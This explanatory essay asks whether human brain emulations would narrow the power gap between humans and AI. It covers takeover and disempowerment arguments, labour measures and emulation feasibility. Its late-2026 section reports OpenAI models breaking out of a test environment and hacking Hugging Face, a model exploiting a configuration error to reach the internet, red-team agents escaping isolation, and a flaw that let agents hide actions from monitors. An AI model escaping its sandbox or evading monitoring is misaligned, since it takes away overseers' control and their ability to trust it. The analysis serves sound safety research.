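# Power disparity between humans and AI: would human-like digital minds narrow it, and does it decide long-run outcomes?

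## The argument that emulated humans would leave us less outmatched

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. Such minds are also called digital people, uploads or ems. Nobody has built one, but emulations have been discussed in connection with the risks from advanced artificial intelligence for more than fifteen years, because they would be software, like AI, but would start out with a human being's memories, habits and attachments. Some writers conclude that people would be safer from AI in a world that also contained emulations, partly because emulations would reduce the power disparity between humans and AI. This disparity is the difference between what the human side and AI systems can each bring about, especially when their goals conflict. The human side here means everyone and everything whose power serves human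 interests.

"Digital people could make AI safer", posted by GMcGowan on 10 June 2022 to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, gives the simplest version of the argument. GMcGowan argues that digital people have many advantages over biological people, but that AI systems have all of those advantages and more, largely because developers optimise them harder for productive tasks and because they will eventually be more generally intelligent than humans. GMcGowan concludes that a world with digital people is at less of a disadvantage to AI than the present world is, and that, all else being equal, a smaller disparity seems likely to lead to better outcomes for humans.

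GMcGowan labelled the post speculation and gave other reasons for wanting emulations early (cheaper human supervision of AI, weaker demand for AI, better-policed computers). The passage on power is four sentences long, and its argument depends on a good deal that those sentences don't cover.

### What an emulation is, and what comes with being software

Definitions of emulation differ over what has to match the original. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, define an emulation as a system that mirrors the causal structure of the brain to a selected level of detail. Salamon, in a 2011 talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, focused on the result, a copy so exact that it has the original person's behaviour, goals and voice. A forum essay, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, adds that the likeness has to last.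 It gives the example of a team that lacks data on some part of the brain and uses machine learning to train a substitute. The resulting system might behave just like a human for thirty seconds and then drift, as learning rules that no human brain uses gradually reshape it.

Bradley and Saad describe another borderline case in a thought experiment about Emma, who begins as an average over brain scans from thousands of volunteers. She can barely think at first, and becomes coherent only after the computational equivalent of several million years of trial and error. Emma has a brain-like architecture, but she is not a copy of any one person. People might trust an emulation because they know the person it came from, and they would have no such reason to trust her.

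Developers design or train purpose-built AI, by contrast, for its tasks. Today's leading systems use deep learning, which adjusts the numerical weights of an artificial neural network until its outputs score well. Such a system may learn a great deal about people from their writing, but developers don't build it from a scan of anyone's brain.

Some advantages come from being software, so both kinds of mind would have them. At any instant, a running program is a long list of numbers in a computer's memory. An operator can pause the mind by saving the list and stopping the machine, then load the list again to resume the same thought. Loading the list onto a thousand machines produces a thousand minds that start with identical skills and memories and then diverge. A faster processor runs the same steps in less time, so an emulation running on one would do more than a day's thinking in a day.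 A biological brain holds its state in living tissue, and nobody knows how to read that state out or load it somewhere else.

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky (2021) suggests that digital people could be sped up, perhaps by thousands or millions of times. A digital person could make hundreds of copies of themselves to try different ways of gaining a skill, then keep the most successful copy and duplicate it. Temporary copies could finish a job and then retire to a pleasant virtual life, running slowly and cheaply. In Salamon's blunter version, someone saves a copy of a worker at peak productivity and restarts from it whenever the worker begins to feel differently.

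All of this applies to purpose-built AI too. Bradley and Saad point out that either kind of system would take vastly more computation to develop than to run, so whoever made one could mass-produce it as cheap labour. In her talk, Salamon gave four reasons why digital intelligence could change the world quickly: copying, faster running, easier coordination among copies of a single mind, and self-improvement. An emulation would have the first three. It would be less able to improve itself, because the brain did not evolve in tidy modules that an engineer could revise one at a time (Salamon compared it to spaghetti code). She still expected some progress from trying variations on a brain, finding one that works, and copying it across all the available hardware. Even so, emulations would probably lag behind AI in self-improvement, the advantage that matters most over a long period.

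### Four premises

Set out in full, the argument needs four premises.

- Timing: emulations exist in useful numbers before, or at the same time as, AI that outmatches humans.
- Capacity: emulations share enough of AI's advantages to narrow the gap materially.
- Allegiance: emulations use their power for human interests, including those of biological humans.
- Outcome: other things equal, a smaller power disparity leads to better outcomes for humans.

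It follows that, other things equal, humans would fare better alongside AI in a world with emulations than in a world of biological humans alone. The premises about timing, capacity and allegiance together imply that the power gap would be smaller, and the outcome premise implies that a smaller gap would be better for humans. GMcGowan defends some of these four premises more than others.

The power passage assumes that emulations will arrive before human-level AI. Elsewhere in the post, GMcGowan treats this as a goal and proposes that people speed up emulation research to achieve it. The argument has force only if someone could do that. Bradley and Saad, who think emulation deserves attention, allow that detailed emulations of the human brain may not be feasible for decades, if ever. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, rates success this century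 as likely unless other forms of AI come first and change the course of events. Karnofsky's view is a bigger problem for the assumption. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, the companion piece to his essay, he says he thinks digital people could come within a few decades mainly because advanced AI might speed up science enough to produce them. AI that could do that might not yet outmatch humans in every area, but it would leave emulations little head start.

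GMcGowan argues that emulations would narrow the gap in capacity because they have "many advantages", but doesn't say by how much. The premise above adds the word "materially", which the argument needs because a trivial narrowing would give nobody a reason to act. GMcGowan also concedes that AI would keep advantages of its own, so the claim is not that emulations would match AI.

The post addresses allegiance outside its passage on power. GMcGowan holds that digital people retain human values and that others can trust their judgement as much as they trust any human's. Even if that is right, it isn't enough for the argument, because humans with ordinary values have often used power against other humans. Salamon made the same point by showing her audience a picture of marching soldiers after telling them that emulations "have our values". Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human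 brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, treats loyalty as a separate matter. He writes that with abundant computing power, emulations could multiply extremely fast, run faster than humans and create even more capable successors, so it would be reassuring if the first ones in wide use were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to the human population. He presents this as something to hope for and work towards.

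When GMcGowan compares "a world with digital people" to AI, the comparison puts emulations and biological humans on the same side. This is the largest unargued assumption in the power passage. If emulations formed their own party, biological humans would face two stronger groups instead of one. Karnofsky, who is not pessimistic about digital people, expects their numbers and speed to make them the dominant political and military players, and thinks they would probably decide what biological humans' lives were like.

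GMcGowan states the outcome premise explicitly, hedged with "seems likely", but offers no argument for it. GMcGowan also qualifies it with "all else being equal", which restricts the claim to pairs of worlds that differ only in the size of the power gap. In both worlds, AI must have the same aims, arrive at the same date and run on the same stock of hardware, and governments must be equally orderly. Real emulations would change most of these conditions, in several ways that GMcGowan lists as counterarguments. Neuroscience done for emulation could give AI developers better algorithms, emulations would create demand for computers that AI could also use, a larger economy would put more money into AI, and rapid social change could leave political institutions less able to deal with these problems.

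Emulations narrow the gap, in proportional terms, only if they multiply the power of the human side by more than their development multiplies the power of AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a single number could measure power, and that biological humans stand at 1 and AI at 10. If emulations loyal to humans add another 1, AI's lead falls from tenfold to fivefold. But if the research and hardware behind the emulations also raise AI from 10 to 30, its lead grows to fifteenfold. So the outcome premise could be true and a programme to build emulations could still leave humans further behind. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues roughly this way. It grants that a true emulation would amount to aligned or mostly aligned AI, "in a sense", but opposes the research because AI developers would exploit its partial results long before anyone had a whole emulation.

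### Earlier versions of the idea

This hope is older than the 2022 post. Salamon's conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* reports a poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, in which the vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer transition to artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI with at least the breadth of human ability). An informal poll of enthusiasts is weak evidence, but the abstract also explains how emulation might help. What psychologists already know about people would help in choosing whom to emulate and in designing institutions for them. Emulated researchers would have a great deal of thinking time for each unit of computing power, which would favour deep theory over brute force in later AI design. Emulations running fast and in many copies could also monitor later, less humanlike systems. This last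 mechanism is closest to the power argument because it depends on emulations matching AI in speed and number.

The 2011 talk makes the argument more fully. MIRI (2014), formerly the Singularity Institute, published the recording and transcript and credits the work jointly to Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, both on its staff at the time of the talk. Salamon argued that emulation would probably improve humanity's chances, mainly by allowing more time for safety work. Her example was an arms race to build AGI in which the leader is four years ahead, as she said the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If the leader reached emulation first and had enough hardware to run its emulated researchers at a thousand times human speed, they would have four thousand years of thinking time to design careful safety measures. Computers would not speed up with them, so those four thousand years would include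 only four years' worth of computer experiments. Salamon noted that computers would seem slower to the researchers, and she counted this as a gain because they could keep better track of the AI programs they were testing.

Salamon also said that emulation "is not a stable state". If human researchers can design AGI, emulated ones can design it faster, so a world that begins with emulations ends either in AGI or in a lasting halt to research. Before then, a clan of copies of one person might take over by economic means or by hacking, or long competition might erode the values that made emulations attractive. She thought business as usual was unstable too. The stable outcomes on her chart were totalitarianism, human extinction, and a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion (a runaway process in which AI improves itself). She wanted to know whether passing through emulation made the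 good outcome more likely. On her view, emulation would narrow the gap between humans and AI only temporarily, and the value of that would depend on what people did before it ended.

She was least sure that emulation could come first, because the hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience it needs also speed up brain-like AI. She concluded that accelerating the research was at least worth investigating.

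Karnofsky's 2021 essays explored how radically digital people could change the world, rather than whether they could protect us from AI. He drew on an earlier thought experiment about a machine that duplicates people, arguing that it might make an economy that now doubles every few decades double every year or even every month. Digital people might have a still larger effect, he argued, since they could also run faster. Their societies could also become extraordinarily stable, because digital people need not age or die and whoever controlled a virtual environment could program it to reset if, say, the ruler changed. Karnofsky concluded that such a future could be very good or very bad, and that the early years might settle which. His essays strongly support the view that emulations would be powerful, but they give much less support to the view that biological humans could rely on that power.

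By 2023, shorter forecasts for AGI had given the idea some urgency. Foresight Institute's *Neurotech workshops reports* describe a workshop that year, chaired by the emulation researcher Anders Sandberg, on which approaches to emulation a coordinated effort could speed up. The hope was that "aligned software intelligence" from human brains might reduce the risk from unaligned AGI.

The main objection is that AI more capable than any emulation would still come to hold most resources and influence, however many emulations there were. This objection rests on a judgement in the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* that emulations are unlikely ever to be competitive with purpose-built AI for cognitive work.

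## What power disparity means and how it could be measured

That objection wrongly assumes that whoever has the most capability must also have the most resources and influence. A system can be extremely capable and own nothing, and a wealthy person can have little say in how their country is run. Whether emulations would narrow the gap depends on which kind of power is at issue.

### Power to and power over

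Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes two meanings of "power". "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, so money, tools and good health all increase it. "Power over" is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Power over others isn't always bad. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their good. When such power is illegitimate, Bales calls it "domination".

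One party can gain the power to do things without anyone else losing it, unlike domination, which always has a victim. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients gain too. Arguments that AI will seek power mostly concern the power to do things. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. Bales points out that human disempowerment doesn't follow from this. Someone who expects disempowerment has to show how AI's gains would come at human expense.

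Bales describes two ways this could happen. AI systems might seek control over humans, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. This would be worthwhile only in what he calls a Goldilocks zone, where AI is strong enough to overpower humans but could still benefit from their work or be threatened by their resistance. He accepts that this zone may not exist. AI systems might also deprive humans without controlling them, for example by taking scarce land or materials, even if humans were neither useful nor threatening.

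Besides domination, Bales distinguishes incapacitation, in which people lose the capacity to build a good daily life, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He ends with ten claims that support the case for radical disempowerment:

- On goals: some AI systems are goal-driven; some of their goals are broad, covering long periods and large scales; humans can't control these goals well enough to make them compatible with human flourishing; and the goals give AI a reason to seek power.
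- On AI's position: goal-driven systems are much more capable than humans at relevant tasks, outnumber humans, and receive substantial power from humans voluntarily.
- On circumstances: the Goldilocks zone exists; force serves AI better than peaceful cooperation; and AI seeks power in settings where its gains disempower others.

Radical disempowerment doesn't require all ten claims to be true, nor would all ten together guarantee it. Bales considers the existing arguments for the claims speculative. Only the claims about AI's position describe a disparity in power, so someone could accept that AI will greatly outmatch humans and still doubt that humans will be much worse off. Emulations loyal to humans would bear most directly on the claims about capability and numbers, but would do little to change AI systems' goals.

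### Four gaps under one name

The word "gap" can refer to a difference in ability (what a party can work out or do with given means), in resources owned, in capacity to coerce, or in influence on decisions. These usually go together, but for any two of them, a party can have one without the other. A brilliant chemist in prison has ability without wealth, force or influence. A child can own an inherited company while trustees vote the shares. A rich merchant without soldiers can lose everything to a king who has them. An army under civilian control could overpower parliament but follows parliament's orders.

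Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, uses a broad measure called optimisation power, an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. It includes allies and resources as well as intelligence. Sotala sees the crucial risk as digital minds that, as a group, have more optimisation power than humanity and very different goals. The distinction between individual and group power matters because competition among copies could push their wages down to the cost of the hardware they run on. Each copy would then be poor, while the copies together would control a great deal of wealth that they could use to get their way only if they cooperated.

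The law might also treat emulations and AI differently. Sotala suggests that an emulation might legally count as the same person as the original, in which case it could keep that person's property. An AI owned by a company would earn money for the company. Emulations could therefore own more than AI even if they were much less capable, for as long as courts enforced this legal difference.

### Shares, losses and speed

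A party's share of power can fall even if it loses nothing in absolute terms. Bales imagines humans keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation there. The human share is then tiny, but life on Earth can be as good as before. Conversely, a war that destroys half of what each side has leaves their shares unchanged.

The absolute amount usually matters more for "power to", while the share matters more for "power over" others and for influence on shared decisions. A family with food, a house and medicine doesn't lose them when someone else acquires a planet. But a founder who keeps a thousand shares while the company issues a million more may become richer and still lose control of the board. Bales therefore counts the galaxy case as disenfranchisement, although he leaves open whether "disempowerment" is the right word for people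 who can still run a flourishing society of their own.

A falling share can also cause an absolute loss if people need something in fixed supply, such as land in a city. Someone whose savings had doubled might still have to leave if rents had risen by more. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's prediction that many billions of digital minds could live in the volume of one present-day skyscraper, paying rents that would exclude most humans.

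The size of a gap is also separate from the speed at which it changes. Suppose AI has been ten times as powerful as the human side for a century. The gap is large, but people have had time to adapt their laws and habits to it. If AI is instead only twice as powerful but the ratio doubles every year, the gap will exceed tenfold within three years, which may be less time than a legislature needs to pass its first serious law on the subject.

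Sotala gives two reasons to expect sudden changes in the balance of power. If digital minds and humans were roughly equal for a while, a hardware breakthrough could end that balance. If the software for digital minds arrived late, there might already be far more computing power than the first ones needed, so their numbers or speed could jump as soon as they existed. GMcGowan's argument leaves out how fast the gap would grow, with or without emulations.

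### Which advantages emulations would share

Sotala's survey of digital minds covers advantages from hardware, self-modification and cooperation, as well as human handicaps that digital minds might avoid. The table shows to what extent emulations would have each advantage.

| Advantage | Emulations | Purpose-built AI |
|---|---|---|
| Running faster than a brain | Yes, on fast enough hardware | Yes |
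| Copying | Yes | Yes |
| Testing modifications on copies | Yes | Yes |
| Working without fatigue | Yes, by restarting from a rested copy | Yes, if developers leave fatigue out |
| Thinking about more things at once | Only after changes to the brain's design | Yes, if the design allows it |
| Cooperating without self-interest | Perhaps, among copies willing to be deleted | Yes, if developers build it that way |
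| Sharing skills as separate modules | Only if someone can isolate skills in a brain | Easier, if developers plan for it |
| Free choice of algorithm | No | Yes |
| A design intended to be easy to understand and modify | No | Yes |
| Freedom from human biases at the outset | No | Possibly |

Purpose-built AI would have the advantages of any software mind, plus those that come from being designed from scratch. Human-like digital minds could share some of its cooperative advantages, but not all. Copies of one person might be willing to make large sacrifices for each other if each accepted deletion as long as other copies survived, but developers could build an AI with no self-interest.

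Even a mind that runs only 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month of extra thinking time each year. But recent growth in computing power has come largely from adding processors rather than making each one faster, and extra processors speed up only the part of a task that can be divided among them. Under Amdahl's law, if that part is a fraction *f* of the task, *n* processors speed up the whole task by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). With 90% of the task divisible and a thousand processors, the factor is only about ten. Sotala suggests that the extra processors might instead work like a larger working memory, allowing a mind to pursue more trains of thought at once. An emulation could benefit from this only if someone understood the brain well enough to extend it.

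AI that can use any algorithm may gain more from that freedom than from any hardware advantage. Sotala cites a report by science advisers to the US president, which found that performance on one production-planning problem improved 43 million-fold between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. One benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule, but emulations would benefit fully from better hardware and much less from better algorithms, because the more of the brain's methods were replaced with superior ones, the less the result would be an emulation. This also supports Salamon's view that emulations would narrow the gap only for a time.

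### Measuring thinking labour

Numbers and speed suggest a simple measure of what a population of minds can do:

effective thinking labour = number of minds × speed × quality

Speed is measured relative to a human worker, and quality is the useful work a mind does per unit of thought, with a typical human worker set at 1. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at fifty times human thinking speed. Even at a quality of 1, those copies would do as much work as about 50 million typical workers.

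*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) uses OpenAI's computing capacity and ChatGPT's traffic to estimate the output of GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, at about 19 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so this output equals that of about 80 million workers. The figure multiplies number by speed, so a few fast copies and many slow ones can produce the same total. It leaves out quality, on which much also depends.

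The piece, published by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates quality using software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. A person's figure for the same day's work is 240,000, which implies a quality between 0.03 and 0.3 and reduces the 80 million workers to between 2.4 million and 24 million. The combined median estimate is 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by a common estimate of the brain's gives only about 100,000 workers, so the same machines can count as 100,000 workers or 80 million, depending on the conversion.

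The formula works reasonably well on any single task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the model it released in September 2026, gives a score of 72.6% on a computer-use test at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. If we use the score as a measure of quality, the newer model is about 1.9 times as fast and 1.1 times as good, so each copy does about twice as much labour.

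However, an average can mislead because quality varies so much between tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from a benchmark of real freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judged the work of Fable 5, an Anthropic model, at least as good as a paid professional's on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the benchmark came out. Adding copies doesn't help with a project that none of them can do, so it would be misleading to enter 0.158 as the quality and conclude that six or seven copies can replace one professional.

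Even when every worker is competent, a group's output is not simply the sum of what each member could produce alone. A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* argues that even millions of virtual researchers might make limited progress, because someone has to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. A million copies of one emulated scientist would have the same difficulty.

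The measure also leaves out control. The crew of a cargo ship does nearly all the work on board, but the owner decides where the ship goes. If AI did 99% of the world's thinking and followed human instructions, the labour gap would be enormous, but humans might still make all the important decisions.

### Whose power obedient AI adds to

AI that follows instructions could count towards human power. Bales notes that in a conflict with a hostile AI, people would use whatever AI they controlled, and that even systems less sophisticated than the hostile AI might help close the gap. But obedient AI follows its owner's instructions, and other people may not share the owner's interests.

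Suppose a thousand people have one unit of power each, and one of them acquires an AI with a thousand units. The group's total power has roughly doubled. If an outside enemy threatens all of them, the other 999 are probably safer than before. But in a dispute, they used to outweigh the AI's owner 999 to 1, and now they are slightly weaker than the owner. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* describes a milder form of this problem, in which AI could add to the largest institutions' existing advantages if only they can afford the most capable agents. Bales mentions the extreme form, in which a group of humans uses AI to seize power from everyone else.

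Obedient AI therefore always adds to its owner's power, but it adds to the power of humans in general only when the owner uses it for purposes other people share, or when other people can make the owner do so. A single total for the human side hides this difference, and would also hide it for emulations if one company owned the computers they ran on.

Obedience may not last, either. Suppose humans have 10 units of power, AI that obeys them has another 10, and hostile AI has 15. The human side leads by 20 to 15. If the obedient AI changes sides, humans trail by 25 to 10, a shift of 20 units, or twice the power of the AI that defected. Total power is therefore a worse measure of the human side's safety when more of it comes from minds whose loyalty is uncertain.

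### The balance in late 2026

AI's abilities match or exceed those of experts on many of the tasks researchers measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and that it has helped solve long-standing open problems. AI does less well on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six models attempted the institute's own tasks and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's general capabilities index.

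Epoch AI estimates that the number of AI agents the world could run at once grew 4.6-fold in a year, and that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents based on frontier models. The human workforce is still much larger, but it can't grow nearly that fast.

People have the advantage in resources. AI systems run on chips that companies own, and their earnings go to those companies or their customers. Epoch AI estimates that three of the best-known developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Emulations would help humans mainly with ability, where AI is gaining on them, and would add little to their existing advantage in ownership.

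People can also halt AI development, at least for a time. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after smaller-scale work resumed, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

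In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

Both halts are good evidence that a company can stop training its most advanced models and will sometimes do so despite the drawbacks. They are weaker evidence that people could stop a system that was trying to resist. One company made both decisions, about its own models, and pausing training doesn't remove the abilities of existing models.

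Owning the computers hasn't given OpenAI complete control over what runs on them. During the September pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that agents escaped their restricted environments, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. In October the safety groups METR and Redwood Research disclosed further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the groups had not verified the fixes.

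## Whether emulations could arrive in time and keep up with AI

Whether emulations could arrive in time to change the balance of power between humans and AI depends mostly on neuroscience. Their ability to keep up after that would depend mostly on the price of computing.

### Scanning a brain and finding its rules

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides whole brain emulation into two tasks. Scanning records which neurons in one particular brain connect to which, through what kind of synapse (the junction where a signal passes from one neuron to the next), and how strongly. Functionalization, the memo's term for the other task, means finding the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. Emulating a particular brain requires both, because a scan can't be run without the rules, and the rules alone describe only brains in general.

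A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and, by the memo's count, 170 trillion synapses. At roughly 100 bits per synapse, a full description would take up about two million gigabytes. Collecting that data would destroy the brain. Technicians would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into 30 to 40 million slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software would then trace every neuron from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes.

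*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, cites an estimate that scanning one human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged in this detail is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected, and the first release of the data contained only 104 corrected cells out of some 16,000.

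A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until its synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes. Stains can then identify the proteins in each synapse, which electron microscopes mostly can't do. By the memo's estimate, 16,000 light microscopes could scan a human brain in a year, for about $4 billion. The estimate assumes engineers can combine the fastest existing optics with the most detailed existing tissue preparation.

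Scanning a brain is mainly a problem of scale, but finding the rules its neurons and synapses follow is a scientific problem that gets harder at longer timescales. Over milliseconds, a neuron adds up incoming signals and either fires or stays silent, and scientists have had well-tested equations describing this for decades. Over seconds, synapses briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Over minutes and hours, they change in longer-lasting ways, and over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones.

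Learning depends on these slower changes, but nobody can watch them happen across a whole brain. Imaging a synapse in enough detail requires killing the tissue, so scientists can't image it again later to see what changed. They can measure neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a living animal. Genes, hormones, sleep, stress and drugs also affect long-term memory, and the simple learning rules in today's models don't account for any of them.

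Small errors in these learning rules could matter a great deal. According to the memo, people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas a common antidepressant changes how someone processes emotion. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore hold a sensible conversation but gradually become a different person, much as someone might after months on a drug.

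Leaving learning out wouldn't solve the problem. With the long-term strength of its synapses frozen, an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it would need to work for weeks to help people deal with AI. An emulated scientist of this kind couldn't remember in the afternoon what she had read in the morning, and a million copies of her would have the same limitation.

Researchers could find the rules by growing neurons, stimulating them in controlled ways, and then reading out their molecular state. According to the memo, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need.

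### Results up to 2026

Zanichelli and colleagues track progress in five species: a worm, the larval zebrafish, the fruit fly, the mouse and the human. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about half of the roughly 300 neurons in the worm *C. elegans* and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. Complete wiring diagrams exist only for small animals. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain contains about 120,000 of the brain's 70 million neurons.

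According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the survey, the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data rather than hardware or algorithms. The shortage may be permanent for humans. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record a whole human brain neuron by neuron, so builders of a human emulation would have to infer what each neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. They call this inference an unsolved challenge and propose working it out first in animals small enough for researchers to measure everything.

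The most publicised results of 2026 concern flies. In March, the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* described the company's video, in which the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted that the brain model dated from a 2024 paper and that Eon had not released the new part, the link between brain and body.

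The 2024 model was a real but limited advance. Schons explains in the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* that its makers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response. The model did not fly, socialise or learn. Eon hoped to emulate a mouse within two years, although a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly and nobody has a complete map of the connections between a mouse's neurons.

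In September, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system by Google, the research centre HHMI Janelia and partners. The newsletter article *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the map covers about 166,700 neurons and that developers soon had versions of it playing video games and trading Bitcoin. These demonstrations show that activity in the network can steer a program, but not that the network behaves like a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues had already counted a complete map of the male fly's nervous system in 2025, so the publication gives little reason to revise their group's forecasts.

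### When a human emulation might arrive

In his essay, Schons, who led the survey project, estimates that a well-validated emulation of a fly or larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years with around $100 million of investment. If that succeeds, he thinks a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The mouse emulation could easily cost ten times as much and take ten years longer, and the human one could take another 20 to 50 years, so his range for a human emulation runs from the late 2040s almost to the end of the century.

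The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, also puts human emulation a few decades away. This is weak confirmation, since the article reports the survey's findings and one of the survey's authors works at the institute.

The budget for a human brain depends on prices continuing to fall. The survey's summary shows the cost of mapping a neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1 each, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $86 billion, not including the cost of modelling them. Prices may well fall further. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that the human correction needed to map a mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million, using expansion microscopy, protein labels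 that give each neuron its own colour, and software that cuts human correction about eightyfold.

The memo's author expects AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, which would put it before even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. Someone who expects AGI only in the second half of the century would give emulation a better chance of arriving first. Schons took up the subject hoping that emulation would make AI safer, but he is now less certain that it will because AI is developing so fast.

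Schons's late-2040s emulation would also differ from the kind of mind the power argument is about. Researchers would almost certainly have to pool data from many brains, so he expects the first emulations to be generic, without any one person's memories and personality. They would be more like Emma, the averaged brain that Bradley and Saad describe, than a digital copy of a trusted colleague. Copying a particular person would take even longer.

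AI itself might speed things up. The memo includes a schedule for building a human emulation with the help of very advanced AI:

- finding the rules, 3–12 months, because each batch of laboratory neurons takes one to three months to mature;
- testing the method on mice, 2–4 months;
- scanning a human brain, 2–4 months, with enormous numbers of microscopes working in parallel.

These steps take between 7 and 20 months if done one after another. Schons thinks about six months is possible only if everything works the first time, and that more than a year is more realistic. The memo's summary allows several years. Schons also doubts that AI would shorten the work as much as enthusiasts hope, because chemistry and physics limit how fast most steps can go, and a failure at any of dozens of stages delays the rest.

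Whether emulations arrive in time therefore depends less on the date of AGI than on how long AI then takes to go from speeding up science to outmatching humans. Emulations will come too late if this takes a few months, but the memo's schedule leaves plenty of time if it takes ten years. In the slower case, people would be relying on powerful AI to build the emulations meant to protect them from it.

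GMcGowan's proposal to speed up emulation research now would help little. By the memo's estimate, spending $100 million before AGI would bring emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because AI would soon redo most of the earlier work better. Even that small gain could matter if governments had paused AI development and the pause was at risk of collapse. It would make the difference if emulations took *T* months to build and the pause lasted that long but ended within the next Δ months, where Δ is the time saved. If the pause has a constant chance *h* of ending each month, the probability of this is about *h*Δe^(−*hT*), which peaks at Δ/(e*T*) when *h* = 1/*T*. With *T* at 12 and Δ at 0.3, that is at most about 0.9%. The 0.3 months is a guess about how much early research would stay useful, but the true figure would have to be ten times higher for the probability to approach 10%.

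### What one emulation would cost to run

Even if emulations arrived in time, each would need about 20,000 H100s (Nvidia AI chips) or the equivalent, according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation would think at most about five times as fast as a person, so an hour's worth of human thinking would cost between $8,000 and $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior knowledge worker.

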